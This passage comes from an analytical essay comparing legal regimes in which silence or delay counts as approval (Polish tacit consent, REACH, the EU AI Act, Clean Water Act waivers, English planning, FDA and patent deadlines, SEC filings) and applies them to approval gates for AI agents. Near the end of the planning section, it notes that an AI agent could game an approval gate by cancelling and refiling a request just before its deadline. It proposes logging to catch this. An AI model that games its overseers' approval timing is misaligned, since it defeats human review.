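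The Sejm's *Uzasadnienie*, the official reasons for the Act, states that officials must still check every application, and that silence only saves them from writing a decision when they find nothing wrong. On this view, silence means that an official has checked the application and approved it, though an outsider can't distinguish this from neglect. For tax cases, the Act requires a note in the file giving the grounds for the silent outcome, so an official must at least state reasons, even if only after the deadline.

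From 2022 to early December 2025, the interior ministry granted 1,771 permits for rescue vehicles and refused 129, or about 7% of those it decided. According to the Sejm's reasons, a case took about 60 days on average, the same as the new limit. Unless the ministry gets faster, many applications will probably run past the limit, including some it would have refused. With a 7% chance of error, approval is better than refusal under the earlier formula only if wrongly giving a vehicle priority does less than about 14 times as much harm as wrongly denying it. This assumes the late cases are no worse than the others. The Act may help by requiring fuller applications from the start, including proof that the vehicle has done rescue work in the past three months.

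Silent approval of tax relief has tighter conditions. It doesn't apply if the deadline falls during a natural disaster, a state of emergency or an epidemic in the tax office's area, or in the 60 days afterwards. The Sejm's reasons include staff absences during the pandemic and floods, and the backlog that builds up meanwhile. This is a sensible way to handle the overload problem that *SARC* raised against fail-open gates, because the default changes when there is good reason to think that nobody is reading. A software gate could do the same by refusing requests whenever its queue is unusually long or its reviewer is off duty.

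The other condition is easier to abuse. If the tax office asks for any missing document or explanation before the deadline, that case can no longer be approved by silence. The official justification is that this reserves silent approval for obvious cases. But an official who is running late can also prevent silent approval simply by asking for one more document.

For some activities, Poland holds the applicant responsible for what the authority didn't check. A concert organizer whose permit was granted by silence must follow the terms of the application and can be imprisoned for breaching them. Waste companies must sign declarations and can be prosecuted for false statements, and silence can't extend a permit to collect infectious medical waste. The threat of punishment works on a company with assets and a reputation. It has no obvious equivalent for an AI agent, though the agent's operator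 could be made liable.

The Polish government has little data for predicting the draft's effects. Rządowe Centrum Legislacji's *Ocena skutków regulacji* (2025), the draft's impact assessment, lists "no data" for the size of many applicant groups and includes no comparison with other countries, on the grounds that the proposals are too specific to Polish law. Spain and Italy don't appear to publish national counts of permits granted by silence either. There also don't seem to be good figures on whether banks lend against such permits, though a permit is of little use to a developer who can't get financing.

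### When delay works as permission

A law can have much the same effect as deemed approval without a rule about silence. Under REACH, the EU's main law on chemicals, companies need the Commission's authorization to use certain substances of very high concern, such as some that cause cancer or damage fertility. A company that applies by the deadline may keep using the substance until the Commission decides. Until then, any conditions or monitoring the Commission might impose don't apply.

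After two expert committees give their opinions, the Commission has three months to draft a decision. The European Ombudsman's *Recommendation on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, from October 2024, found that drafting took 14.5 months on average. In some cases, the whole procedure after the opinions took up to 54 months.

The delay most benefits the companies with the weakest case. Suppose that two firms each earn €100,000 a month from a substance, and that only one deserves an authorization. That firm could have carried on anyway, perhaps under stricter conditions, so the extra 11.5 months bring it little except uncertainty. The other earns €1.15 million that it would have lost with a prompt refusal, even if its application is eventually refused.

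Under REACH, a vague application can benefit the applicant, who keeps working while the Commission seeks the missing document. With ordinary deemed approval, a missing document stops the clock and delays the applicant's permit. The first check on a REACH application only established whether "all the boxes have been ticked", and the Ombudsman concluded that some companies might be exploiting this by sending in too little information. She had inspected the files of twelve applications and found that some left serious doubts unresolved for too long, when the Commission should have settled them at the start. This evidence doesn't show how many companies withheld information on purpose.

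The Commission disputed this account of the causes. According to the European Ombudsman's June 2025 *Decision on the risk management of dangerous chemical substances*, it blamed an unexpected surge of applications, court rulings that made it reassess every pending case, and disagreements among national governments. It also argued that it couldn't just refuse more applications, because the expert committees had supported almost all of those processed so far and the companies would sue. This is a fair objection to the idea that most applicants were stalling. The Ombudsman replied that serious uncertainty should lead to a refusal, since the law puts the burden of proof on the applicant. She upheld her finding of maladministration.

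The backlog has also affected which substances need permission. The Commission told the Ombudsman that it had become more cautious about adding substances to the authorization list. It considered restrictions less burdensome because they apply without anyone having to file or judge an application. That may well be good policy. Software teams do the same when they tire of prompts and replace them with a fixed rule, and in both cases the result depends on how strict the rule is.

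REACH is unusual because the activity is already under way when the company applies. An agent that asks for permission to keep running a process it has already started would be in the same position. Waiting for an answer would let that process continue, so it is a less cautious default there than it sounds.

### Silence in the EU AI Act

The EU AI Act of 2024 treats silence as consent in one place. Article 60 lets companies test certain high-risk AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants, in real conditions before putting them on the market. The company must first send a testing plan to the national market surveillance authority. If the authority doesn't answer within 30 days, the test and the plan count as approved. In countries whose law has no tacit approval, the test still needs an authorization and could wait indefinitely.

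The other conditions in Article 60 make this default easier to accept. A test may last up to six months, with one possible extension of another six. The people involved must normally give informed consent, qualified staff must oversee the test, and it must be possible to reverse or disregard what the system predicts, recommends or decides. The authority can also inspect a test and stop it. These conditions reduce the harm from a bad plan that nobody read, but they may not eliminate it, since a job applicant whom the software wrongly rejected can't easily get the post once someone else has started.

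Article 14 requires human oversight of high-risk systems but has no general rule for an overseer who doesn't respond. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, guard against relying on it too much, override its output and stop it safely. A system that waits for approval could meet these requirements, and arguably one that acts unless somebody objects could too, provided that the overseer has a real chance to step in. Letting a system act without approval while its overseer is asleep would therefore be hard to defend under Article 14, although the article doesn't explicitly forbid it.

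Under the Act as adopted, both articles were to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the requirements for high-risk systems, including Article 14, until December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring, and August 2028 at the latest for AI built into regulated products. The proposal did not delay Article 60, so on that timetable companies could run tests approved by silence more than a year before the oversight rules applied to the finished product.

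Article 14 does settle what happens when a reviewer doesn't answer in remote biometric identification, such as picking a face out of a crowd. Nobody may act on a match until two competent people have each verified and confirmed it, so a missing answer from either one blocks action. However, EU or national lawmakers can waive the second check for police, border, migration and asylum work if they consider it disproportionate.

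## How applicants and officials work around deadlines for water and planning permits

Polish tax officials can pause a deadline on their own, but in the United States and England applicants often agree to give officials more time, because an official who runs out of time may refuse the request. American dam owners have done this by filing the same request again, and English builders have done it by agreeing to a later date after the deadline has passed.

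### How a state loses its say over a dam

Section 401 of the US Clean Water Act gives states a say over dams, pipelines, bridges and other projects that need a federal permit. If a project may discharge anything into federally protected waters, the state has to certify that the discharge will meet water quality requirements. The state can refuse, which blocks the federal permit, or certify with conditions that become part of the permit. Approved Native American tribes have the same power.

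The state must act within a "reasonable period" of at most one year, which defaults to six months if the state and the federal agency can't agree on one. A state that doesn't act in time waives its power, and any decision it makes after the federal agency has issued the permit has no legal force. Congress wanted to stop a state's "sheer inactivity" from holding up federal applications, according to *Updating the Water Quality Certification Regulations* (2026), a proposal by the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), which writes the detailed rules for section 401.

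If a state doesn't answer a request under section 401 of the Clean Water Act in time, the federal agency still has to decide whether to approve a dam, but without the state's veto or conditions. A software gate that needs two approvals would work the same way if it dropped a reviewer who didn't answer and let the other decide alone.

A state that is still studying a dam near the end of its one-year deadline can refuse certification, approve a project it doesn't fully understand, or let the deadline pass and lose its say. Applicants usually don't want a refusal either, so they would withdraw the request and file it again, which seemed to give the state another year.

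Some applicants also benefit from delay. Dam licenses last 30 to 50 years. When one expires, the Federal Energy Regulatory Commission (FERC), which licenses hydropower, must renew it a year at a time on the old terms until it issues a new license or the government takes over the dam. The D.C. Circuit (2025), a federal appeals court in Washington, explained this rule in *Nevada Irrigation District v. FERC*. A dam owner who expects expensive new conditions therefore benefits from waiting, much as a chemical company does while it awaits a decision under REACH.

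### The Klamath dams

PacifiCorp, a power company, ran a series of old dams on the Klamath River in California and Oregon. Their 1954 license expired in 2006, and they didn't meet modern environmental standards. In 2004 the company applied to relicense the upper dams and close the lower ones, and in 2006 it asked both states for certification.

In 2010 PacifiCorp agreed with the states, farmers, conservation groups and several tribes on a plan to close the dams by 2020. Until then, the states would put their reviews on hold, and PacifiCorp would withdraw and refile its requests "as necessary to avoid the certifications being deemed waived". Every year it sent a one-page letter withdrawing its request and resubmitting the same one. The D.C. Circuit's *Hoopa Valley Tribe v. Federal Energy Regulatory Commission* (2019) describes the practice as lasting more than a decade but doesn't give the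 number of letters, which would be twelve at one a year from 2007 to 2018.

The Hoopa Valley Tribe, whose reservation is downstream of the dams, was not a party to the agreement. In May 2012 it asked FERC to declare that the states had waived their power. FERC refused in June 2014, reasoning that each resubmission was a new request with its own one-year deadline. The tribe went to court that December. The court put the case on hold when the parties revised their plan and took it up again in May 2018. It ruled for the tribe on 25 January 2019, more than six years after the tribe's first petition.

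The court held that PacifiCorp had never made a new request, so the original year had run out long ago and both states had lost their authority over certification. The states couldn't claim they lacked information, because the request had been complete and ready for review for more than a decade. Licensing had also stalled on rivers other than the Klamath. When the parties filed their briefs, 27 of the 43 license applications before FERC were waiting for a state's certification, four of them for more than ten years. These figures don't show how many of the applicants had refiled.

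FERC objected that a waiver would achieve nothing, because FERC would have to deny the license and PacifiCorp would then need a plan for closing the dams, which the same states would have to certify. The court answered that practical concerns couldn't override the statute, and that the ruling would at least give the tribe and FERC a chance to rejoin the negotiations. The agreement may have been a reasonable way to remove old dams, though the federal money it depended on never came. But the deadline also protected people outside the agreement, and the company and the states had set it aside without asking them.

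### What states and applicants can still do

The *Hoopa Valley* court did not decide whether a genuinely new request restarts the year, and later rulings have read the decision narrowly. According to EPA, appeals courts in 2021 and 2022 found no waiver where the applicant had chosen to withdraw, even if the state had gone along. In May 2025, in *Village of Morrisville v. FERC*, the D.C. Circuit (2025) said that *Hoopa Valley* concerned an agreement made solely to delay certification. Morrisville, a village in Vermont, had withdrawn and refiled its requests and then argued that the state had waived its power. According to the law firm Troutman (2025), the village lost because it had acted alone to get more favorable conditions. The Nevada Irrigation District, which runs two hydropower projects in California, lost a similar case that July because FERC had found too little evidence of coordination.

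These cases depend on proof of an arrangement between the state and the applicant. The Klamath parties had put theirs in a contract, but an arrangement made by phone in the eleventh month would be much harder to prove. The rulings therefore give states and applicants a reason to put less in writing.

A state can also deny the request "without prejudice", which lets the applicant file again. The D.C. Circuit has treated such a denial as acting on the request, most recently in a 2022 case that EPA cites, so the state keeps its power. The applicant loses about as much time as it would by withdrawing. It gets a decision that it may be able to challenge, but also a refusal on its record.

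New York instead tried to delay the start of the year, arguing that it began only when the state considered an application complete. Another federal appeals court rejected this in 2018 and held that the year begins when the state receives the request, because otherwise a state could keep asking for information indefinitely.

EPA has changed how far it restricts these methods. Its 2020 rule barred states from asking applicants to withdraw and refile. The 2023 rule dropped that ban and let states add to the list of what a request must contain. On 2 December 2026, EPA announced a rule that restores the ban and sets one checklist for every request (EPA, 2026). The rule takes effect on 2 February 2027, according to ECOticias' *Some states and Tribes opposed it* (2026).

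The January proposal for this rule explains that EPA banned states from asking applicants to withdraw, rather than trying to judge a state's motives, because motives would be hard to establish. Applicants could still withdraw on their own, and states could still deny without prejudice. A state could therefore tell an applicant in month eleven that it was heading for a denial, and the applicant could then withdraw. If applicants don't withdraw, the ban may lead to more denials.

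The checklist gives applicants more certainty, but a state could still dispute whether a map or site description was good enough to count, since under the proposal the year doesn't start if any required item is missing. The proposal also removed automatic extensions for natural disasters and government closures. A state whose office had flooded would need the federal agency to agree to more time, and even then could not go beyond a year. In Poland, by contrast, silent approval of tax relief stops during a disaster.

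### Fifty-six days in England

English planning law gives general permission for some kinds of development, such as converting certain farm buildings to commercial use. The owner may still need the council's "prior approval" on matters such as traffic or contaminated land. If the council doesn't notify the owner of a decision within 56 days of receiving the application, the owner may begin.

Councils often send refusals late, according to the law firm Stephens Scown, and a late refusal has no effect unless the owner had agreed to an extension. But a council's silence helps the owner only if the general permission covered the project. In one case, a council that hadn't replied argued afterwards that the owner had never had the right to turn a barn into a house, but the owner won on appeal. Other owners can apply for a certificate of lawfulness. They must show that the project qualified, that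 they applied and that the council didn't answer in time. Without a certificate, they may have trouble selling the property or getting a mortgage.

A council also keeps its power to decide if it answers on time but badly. Cornerstone Barristers' *Quashing of timely prior approval under the GPDO* (2026) describes a case in which East Devon's council approved a new use for a supposed farm building within the 56 days. The council later conceded that it hadn't properly considered whether the building was agricultural, and agreed to have the approval annulled. An objector argued that this left the owner with deemed consent, and sought remedies for herself on that basis. The High Court disagreed, holding that the council had still given notice in time. The council got another 56 days to decide. The ruling avoids the odd result of a successful challenge to a permit producing the same permit. It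 also means that a council can protect its position with a careless decision made in time, even though a careful refusal made a day late usually has no effect.

This gives a council a strong reason to refuse defensively, because time is short rather than because it has found anything wrong. Suppose nobody has checked the traffic around a barn conversion by day 55. There is a 10% chance that the project would do £50,000 of harm, and refusing a harmless project would cost its owner £8,000. By the earlier formula, approval loses £5,000 on average and refusal £7,200, so approval is better overall. But the owner bears most of the cost of a wrong refusal, while residents will blame the council for a dangerous junction. If the council gives the owner's loss only a tenth of its weight, it counts the average loss from refusal as £720, against £5,000 for approval, and so it refuses.

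There is only indirect evidence, from ordinary planning applications, that councils refuse permission just because a deadline is approaching. The Planning Advisory Service, which advises English councils, warns against "prematurely refusing permission" for this reason. The warning suggests that such refusals happen, or at least that people in the field expect them, but it doesn't show how often they happen.

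### Decisions that are late but count as on time

For ordinary applications, English councils have 8 weeks to decide on minor development and 13 on major development, or 16 if the project needs an environmental assessment. If the council doesn't decide in time, the applicant doesn't get permission automatically but can appeal. The council must refund the fee if it takes more than 16 weeks to decide a minor application or 26 to decide a major one. If the applicant and the council agree in writing to extend the time, the applicant loses the right to the refund, and the government counts the decision as on time if it meets the agreed date, however late that is.

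*The Use and Impact of Extensions of Time (EoTs) in Planning Practice* (Dobson, 2025), a University of Reading study, examines how people use these agreements. It draws on interviews with ten senior planning consultants, who handle applications for private clients. Most had once worked for councils, but no council staff at the time took part, so the study gives only the applicants' side of the negotiation.

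The consultants accepted extensions in principle. In one consultant's example of a proper request, the council writes in week seven to explain that the highways department has a three-week backlog and proposes a new date three weeks later. The consultants were annoyed when they heard nothing until well after the deadline, then learned that the decision was ready and that the council would release it once they agreed to an extension. One called this "ransoming my decision". Another said that clients always agree, because they want to stay on good terms with the council.

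According to one consultant, some planning officers wrote that they would treat three days without an objection as agreement to extend the decision deadline. These councils were using deemed approval against applicants to excuse their own failure to decide on time, although the guidance says both sides must agree to an extension.

The official figures for 2023–24, as Dobson reports them, show how much these agreements matter.

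| Type of application | Decided within the legal limit | Counted as on time |
|---|---|---|
| Minor | 38% | 85% |
| Major | 20% | 90% |

So more than half of the "on-time" decisions on minor applications, and more than three-quarters of those on major ones, were on time only because of an agreement. Some of these agreements were planned before the application went in, so the figures don't show how often applicants were pressed into agreeing at the last minute. The share of district council decisions covered by an agreement of any kind rose from 6% in 2014–15 to 43% in 2023–24.

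Councils' net spending on planning fell by 43% between 2009–10 and 2020–21, and the consultants accepted that many officers had more cases than they could handle. The government also ranks councils by how many decisions they make on time and can put the worst into "special measures". An overworked officer can improve that figure much faster by getting a signature than by clearing the backlog.

In March 2024 the government proposed to end extensions for householder applications, such as those for home improvements, and to allow only one for other projects. The change of government that July interrupted the plan. The plan would have made the figures less misleading, but it would also have given officers more reason to refuse an application when they hadn't finished the case and couldn't extend the deadline.

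### Four ways to stop the clock

| Method | What happens | Who tends to gain | Who tends to lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | The applicant withdraws the request and files it again | A reviewer who needs time, and an applicant who fears refusal or profits from delay | Outsiders who want a decision |
| Extend | Both sides agree on a later date | The reviewer's record, and an applicant whose case needs more work | Applicants who agree under pressure |
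| Declare incomplete | The reviewer says that the time hasn't started or has paused | The reviewer, and an applicant who would otherwise get a refusal | Applicants whose files were complete |
| Refuse defensively | The reviewer refuses because time is short | The reviewer, and opponents of the project | Applicants with sound projects |

A reviewer needs the applicant's cooperation to restart or extend the deadline, but can declare an application incomplete or refuse it without that cooperation. If a government bans restarts and extensions without adding staff, reviewers are likely to declare more applications incomplete and refuse more of them. In England they may already be delaying the start of the review period, since one consultant reported councils taking more than eight weeks just to register a minor application as valid. Pauses also occur where an unanswered application is not approved,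 as in reviews of new chemicals. Counting the days from first filing to final decision, including every withdrawal, pause and refiling, would expose most of these delays. However, a quick refusal made to avoid missing the deadline would still look like good service unless the applicant filed again.

An AI agent could restart the clock by cancelling an approval request just before its time limit and sending an identical one. A reviewer could restart it by returning the request with a question, or could clear the queue at the end of a shift by refusing whatever was left. The log should therefore link each new request to the original and keep the first submission time. Otherwise the share of requests answered in time, *a* in the earlier formula, will look too high. If reviewers catch 80% of harmful requests and *a* is really 20%, a fail-closed gate can tolerate 83% extra bypass. An operator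 who believes *a* is 90% will conclude that the gate can tolerate only 12%.

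## Drug and patent reviews under time pressure

A reviewer who is short of time can also approve an application without examining it properly. The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which decides which medicines companies may sell, works to deadlines, and US patent examiners get a limited number of hours for each application. Neither agency treats silence as approval, so a company whose drug review runs late has to keep waiting. Their records therefore show how time pressure affects the answers reviewers give, separately from the effects of reviewers not answering.

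### The FDA's deadlines

Before 1992 the FDA had no time limit for reviewing a new drug, and critics complained that it took too long to approve drugs it was going to approve anyway. That year Congress let it charge drug companies fees to pay for more reviewers. In return, the FDA agreed to decide nine out of ten applications on time. The limit for a standard review was 12 months and fell to 10 after 1997. The limit is six months for priority drugs, which offer a significant improvement or treat conditions with no satisfactory treatment.

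No law requires the FDA to meet these deadlines, as KFF Health News' *Medications Approved by FDA Under Deadlines Set by Congress* pointed out in 2008. The agency is under pressure to meet them because missing too many could cost it tens of millions of dollars in fees that it needs for staff. Once a drug is late, however, it can no longer count towards the target, so the FDA has less reason to hurry.

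In *The Complications of Controlling Agency Time Discretion*, Carpenter, Chattopadhyay and colleagues (2012) studied the timing of FDA approvals for 1,034 new drugs between 1950 and 2008. For each month of review, they estimated the likelihood that the FDA would approve a drug still waiting for a decision. With a six-month deadline, approval was about eight times as likely in the sixth month as in the fourth. By the eighth month, the likelihood had fallen to about a twelfth of its peak. Reviews from before 1992 show no such peak. When the deadline for standard drugs moved from month 12 to month 10, the peak moved with it, which is hard to explain unless the deadline caused the peak.

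### Safety problems after last-minute approvals

In March 2008 Daniel Carpenter, Evan Zucker and Jerry Avorn reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* that 14% of drugs approved near their deadline later had severe safety problems, compared with 3% of other drugs. They counted a problem as severe if the drug left the market for safety reasons or received a "black box" warning, the most serious kind on an American drug label.

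The FDA found mistakes in the data. KFF Health News' *Revised Study Maintains Link Between FDA Approvals Made Soon Before Deadlines* describes Carpenter's reply that July, which included a 151-page memo. He admitted leaving out "four or five" black-box warnings but said the FDA's records were also missing many. The corrected rates were 15% for 88 drugs approved near the deadline and 5% for 226 others, so the first rate was three times the second, down from nearly five times.

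Those percentages amount to about 13 drugs in the first group and 11 in the second. Four more warnings in the second group would have reduced the ratio to a little over two, so a few disputed records can change it a lot.

The 2012 study by Carpenter and colleagues compared drugs approved in the last two months before the deadline with drugs approved at any other time. It covered 337 new drugs approved from 1993 to 2007 and adjusted for the disease, the year, priority status, the company's experience and the number of existing drugs for the same disease. The table gives the odds of each later problem for drugs approved in those two months, relative to the others. The 95% ranges are calculated from the study's standard errors.

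| Later problem | Odds relative to other drugs | 95% range |
|---|---|---|
| New black-box warning | 3.27 times | 1.2 to 8.7 |
| Withdrawal for safety reasons | 6.92 times | 1.5 to 32 |
| Discontinued dosage form | 1.54 times | 0.8 to 2.9 |

The withdrawal figure is the least precise because few drugs are ever withdrawn, even though it sounds the most alarming. The result for discontinued products is compatible with no effect, and companies often drop a product because it sells poorly.

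A hurried approval can do harm even if the drug deserved to be on the market. At the end of the process, reviewers settle the label, including its warnings and which patients shouldn't take the drug. In a 2003 government survey, FDA staff complained of too little time for this work and for consulting outside experts. Carpenter and colleagues also found that drugs reviewed under deadlines were less likely to go before an expert advisory committee. Among those drugs, they found weaker evidence that the ones approved at the last minute were less likely to have had such a review.

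FDA researchers rejected the link with safety. Schick, Lanthier and Nardinelli reran the 2012 analysis after correcting what they considered clear errors in the data and adding factors they thought it had wrongly left out. The relationship was then neither robust nor statistically significant. In a separate study of 219 drugs, *Evaluation of Pre-marketing Factors to Predict Post-marketing Boxed Warnings and Safety Withdrawals*, another FDA team led by Schick (2017) also found no association between the timing of a review and later problems. But they did find that priority drugs were about 3.5 times as likely as others to get a new boxed warning. According to *FDA Officials* (Mezher, 2017), the team attributed this to doctors accepting more risk from drugs for serious conditions.

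Priority status could distort the comparison, because the last two months make up a third of a six-month review but only a fifth of a ten-month one. But the 2012 study adjusted for priority status, so it can't fully explain the disagreement. Only 11 of the 219 drugs in the FDA's study were withdrawn, too few for its null result to rule out a moderate effect. The FDA researchers were also defending their own agency's decisions, much as Carpenter was defending his published findings. The evidence that deadlines change when the FDA approves drugs is therefore much stronger than the evidence that they make those drugs less safe.

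Begosh, Goldsmith and colleagues, in *Black Box Warnings and Drug Safety*, found no significant difference in the rate of black box warnings between drugs approved before and after the 1992 law. This comparison favors the FDA, but it doesn't isolate the effect of deadlines, because the law also brought in money for reviewers. Extra staff could have improved most reviews while the deadline made some last-minute ones worse, leaving the overall rate about the same.

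### Whether harder cases explain the pattern

A drug with worrying trial results might take until the deadline to review and later prove dangerous, even if nobody rushed the review. To account for this, the 2012 study matched last-minute drugs with similar ones approved at other times. It also compared them with drugs that had reached the same stage of review before 1992, when reviews had no deadline, and the association remained. These comparisons help, but the data don't record how worried the reviewers were about each drug.

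Approval dates around holidays offer a better test of the effect of time pressure, because a hard case may take until its deadline but has no obvious reason to finish just before a holiday. *Internal Deadlines, Drug Approvals, and Safety Problems* (Cohen, Gurun and Li, 2020) found that December accounted for about 15% of American approvals and 21% of those in a group of European and Asian countries, compared with the 8% or so expected if approvals were spread evenly over the year. Approvals also rose in the United States in the week before Thanksgiving, and in China, Japan and South Korea before Lunar New Year. Neither holiday had this effect in countries that don't celebrate it. The authors think regulators were trying to finish pending work before the breaks.

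Drugs approved in December had about 20% more reported adverse effects than comparable drugs. With the fullest controls, the difference was clear in the EU data but only borderline in the American data. The December drugs were no more novel and had not spent unusually long under review, so regulators don't seem to have saved difficult cases for the end of the year. Cohen and colleagues also found no sign that companies timed risky applications to fall due in December. In years when December had an unusually large share of approvals, December drugs had more reported adverse effects per drug, as one would expect if workload were the cause.

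These reports are an imperfect measure of safety, because a popular drug attracts more of them and a report doesn't prove that the drug caused the harm. Adjusting for the number of users in the United States didn't change the result. The paper's estimate that rushed reviews cause between 1,400 and 9,000 deaths a year is much more speculative. The low figure assumes that 77 December approvals each bring 240 extra reports, that 7.6% of the reports involve deaths, and that the rushed review is responsible for all of those deaths. It also leaves out patients who benefited from getting a drug sooner.

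Both research teams studied only approved drugs. A refusal also meets the FDA's deadline and often sends the work back to the company, so hurried reviewers may have refused good drugs too, like the English councils that refuse because time is short. Cohen and colleagues suspect that regulators lean towards approval because people judge them by the number of drugs they approve. A refusal brings immediate complaints from the company and perhaps from patients, while the harm from a bad approval can take years to appear. Without dated records of refusals, these studies can't show how many good drugs the rush held back.

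FDA reviewers may now be under more pressure. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) reports that the agency was still short of staff in November after a mass departure the year before. The agency also seems to have paused a pilot program for especially fast reviews, according to *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures* (Liu, 2026). Vacancies don't prove that decisions are late. Even if decisions are on time, the reviews may have suffered, because a short-staffed agency can meet its deadlines by spending less time on each drug.

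### Patent examiners with fewer hours

Patent examiners have a more direct reason to approve an application when time runs out. The law presumes that an application meets the requirements, so an examiner who wants to refuse it must find and explain a reason. Suppose she searches earlier inventions for ten hours and finds nothing that rules out a patent on a hinge. Another ten hours might turn up an identical hinge in an old Japanese patent, but if she has to stop now, she has no grounds for refusal and will grant the patent.

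Patent examiners spend an average of 19 hours on an application, according to Michael Frakes and Melissa Wasserman, law professors who have studied the effect of examiners' time limits. In written answers to the US Senate, Wasserman said each promotion cuts the time allowed by about 10% to 15%. Examiners at the top grade get about half as long as those at the bottom.

*Is the Time Allocated to Review Patent Applications Inducing Examiners to Grant Invalid Patents?* (Frakes and Wasserman, 2014) used these promotions to study time pressure. It followed individual examiners as their time per application fell, and found that they examined applications less closely and granted more of them. Comparing senior and junior staff instead could be misleading, since lenient examiners might be more likely to stay and win promotion.

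Frakes and Wasserman's data covered 1.4 million applications. Examiners at the top grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at the lowest grade in the comparison, according to IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019). If the lowest-grade examiners granted 60 of every 100 applications, the top-grade examiners would grant about 77. Frakes and Wasserman estimated that doubling all examiners' time would lower the office's overall grant rate by 19 percentage points.

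Promoted examiners have more experience and less time, and either could lead them to grant more patents. The patent-law blog Written Description (2014) cited earlier work by Mark Lemley and Bhaven Sampat, who found that experienced examiners grant more patents. One way to separate the two effects is to look at examiners who stay in the same grade for several years. Experience should raise their grant rate gradually, while a cut in hours should produce a jump at promotion. Frakes and Wasserman (2017) broke down grant rates this way in a comment to the Patent Office, but warned that separating the effects is very difficult, especially in the lower grades, where examiners often don't stay long.

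A higher grant rate may not be a mistake, since senior examiners might recognize good inventions faster or junior ones might refuse too many. Frakes and Wasserman found signs that the additional patents were of below-average quality, which counts against both explanations. To conclude that many were invalid, they also assume that examiners with enough time usually decide correctly. That is reasonable, but an examiner with unlimited time and a habit of looking for faults could also refuse good applications.

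IPWatchdog quoted a critic who objected that nobody should expect a perfect patent for $10,000 to $20,000, and that the system for challenging patents is rigged against their owners. The second complaint is a reason not to judge examiners by how many of their patents fail later, but it doesn't explain why the same examiner grants more after a promotion. The complaint about cost is more relevant. At 19 hours per application, doubling the time for 100 applications would take another 1,900 hours. If the estimate is right, the extra time would prevent 19 grants, or one for every 100 hours. That would be worthwhile if the bad patent would have blocked a whole industry, but not if nobody would ever have used it.

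### When a faster reviewer lets more harm through

A time limit on an approval gate can raise the share of requests that reviewers answer (*a* in the earlier formula) but lower the share of harmful requests they catch (*c*). Suppose a manager presses reviewers to answer faster, and *a* rises from 90% to 99% while *c* falls from 80% to 60%. The share of harmful actions that run then rises from 18% to about 40% under fail-closed, and from 28% to about 41% under fail-open. The increase is larger under fail-closed because the additional requests that reviewers now answer would otherwise have been blocked.

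Whether to hurry the reviewer depends on the cost of a mistake. Assuming 0.5% of requests are harmful and each harmless request blocked costs $40, time pressure raises the average loss per request under fail-closed from about $49 to $99 if a harmful action costs $50,000. If a harmful action costs only $500, the pressure lowers the average loss from about $4.40 to $1.40, because the gate blocks less harmless work. Hurrying the reviewer therefore makes sense for small, repairable actions, but for dangerous ones it would be better to let more requests lapse and be refused.

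The drug and patent studies can't supply the real values of *a* and *c* for an approval gate or show how a reviewer would behave if her silence counted as approval. She might examine requests more carefully, as the Dutch officials did to avoid a harmful permit, or she might stop opening them because the system would approve them anyway.

The studies suggest changes to how approval gates collect answers. At many gates, a reviewer can approve with a single click but is asked to explain a refusal. Refusing therefore takes more work, which gives a tired reviewer the same reason to say yes as a patent examiner. Asking for a short reason when a reviewer approves a dangerous action would make the effort more equal, although reviewers could soon learn to paste the same sentence every time.

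Cohen and colleagues suggest giving drugs approved in a year-end rush a second review in January before they go on sale. A software team could similarly hold risky actions that a reviewer approved in the last minutes of a shift until someone else checks them the next morning. This would delay some good work, but only work approved when the reviewer was most likely to be rushing to finish.

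## US filings that take effect while the regulator cannot act

A drug company whose review runs late has to wait, but American law lets some other applicants go ahead once a deadline passes. The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) oversees the sale of shares to the public, and FERC, which licenses dams, also oversees wholesale electricity prices. Filings with either agency can take effect without anyone approving them. About the closest legal parallel to an approval step with an absent reviewer occurred in the autumn of 2025, when filings repeatedly took effect this way at the SEC because most of its staff were on unpaid leave.

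### Why companies give up the 20-day rule

A company that wants to sell shares to the public must file a registration statement describing its business, finances and risks, and can't sell until the statement takes effect. Under section 8(a) of the Securities Act, that happens automatically on the twentieth day after filing unless the SEC intervenes.

The 20 days rarely run out, because companies add a short passage called a delaying amendment to their filings. It postpones the effective date until the company removes it or the SEC sets a date. SEC staff can then send comments, the company revises its filing, and when it is ready to sell, it asks the SEC to put the statement into effect. *Commission's Rules of Practice* (SEC, 2025) explains that this lets companies time a sale to suit the market. A company relying on the 20-day rule would normally have to state its price in the filing and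 hope the price still made sense almost three weeks later. Companies also prefer to have SEC staff review their disclosures, according to *Shutdown silver lining* (Loizos, 2025).

The statute is fail-open, but most applicants choose to make their own filings fail-closed. In May 2026 the SEC proposed making this the formal default. According to the law firm SRFC (2026), the SEC would treat an ordinary filing as delayed unless the company included a statement choosing the 20-day route.

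### The 2025 shutdown

The federal government ran out of funding on 1 October 2025 and stayed shut for 43 days. Gibson Dunn's *Initial Impacts of the Government Shutdown on SEC Operations* reports that the SEC had warned it couldn't act on requests to put filings into effect until its funding returned. About 90% of its staff were on furlough, according to Loizos. A company that kept its delaying amendment would have to wait until the shutdown ended, and nobody knew when that would be.

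A company that waited could miss its chance to sell shares that year. IFR's *US IPO market hacks the government shutdown* explains that many companies' second-quarter accounts would be out of date after 12 November, so the SEC would have to review their third-quarter results as well. In mid-October, a Wells Fargo banker said in Bloomberg Law's *US IPO Candidates Have Four Weeks to Pick From as Shutdown Drags* (2025) that only about four usable weeks remained before year-end.

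Some companies therefore removed their delaying amendments, which started the 20 days. MapLight Therapeutics, a California biotech company, did so on 6 October. It had to commit that day to a price of $17 a share for 14.75 million shares, or about $251 million, according to IFR's *Eight US IPOs poised to break through government shutdown* (2025). MapLight had expected its filing to take effect on 26 October, though its law firm, Cooley (2025), gives the 25th. MapLight completed the pricing on the 26th. Ervine (2025), in *IPO Prices After Registration Statement Effective Under 8(a)*, thought it was the first operating company to price an initial public offering (IPO) this way during the shutdown.

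On 9 October the SEC said it wouldn't recommend enforcement against companies that left the price out of a filing on the 20-day route, as Fenwick's *SEC Allows Registration Statements to Take Effect During Government Shutdown* (2025) reported. This removed much of the route's commercial drawback. Navan, which sells travel software, filed with a price range on 10 October and raised $923 million at the end of the month.

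Lawyers at Cleary Gottlieb counted 132 filings that used the automatic route between 1 October and 6 November, among the two main types of form for share sales (Wang, Pinnamaneni and Bee, 2025, *Taking the Plunge*).

| Kind of filing | Number |
|---|---|
| Resale of shares that investors already held | 51 |
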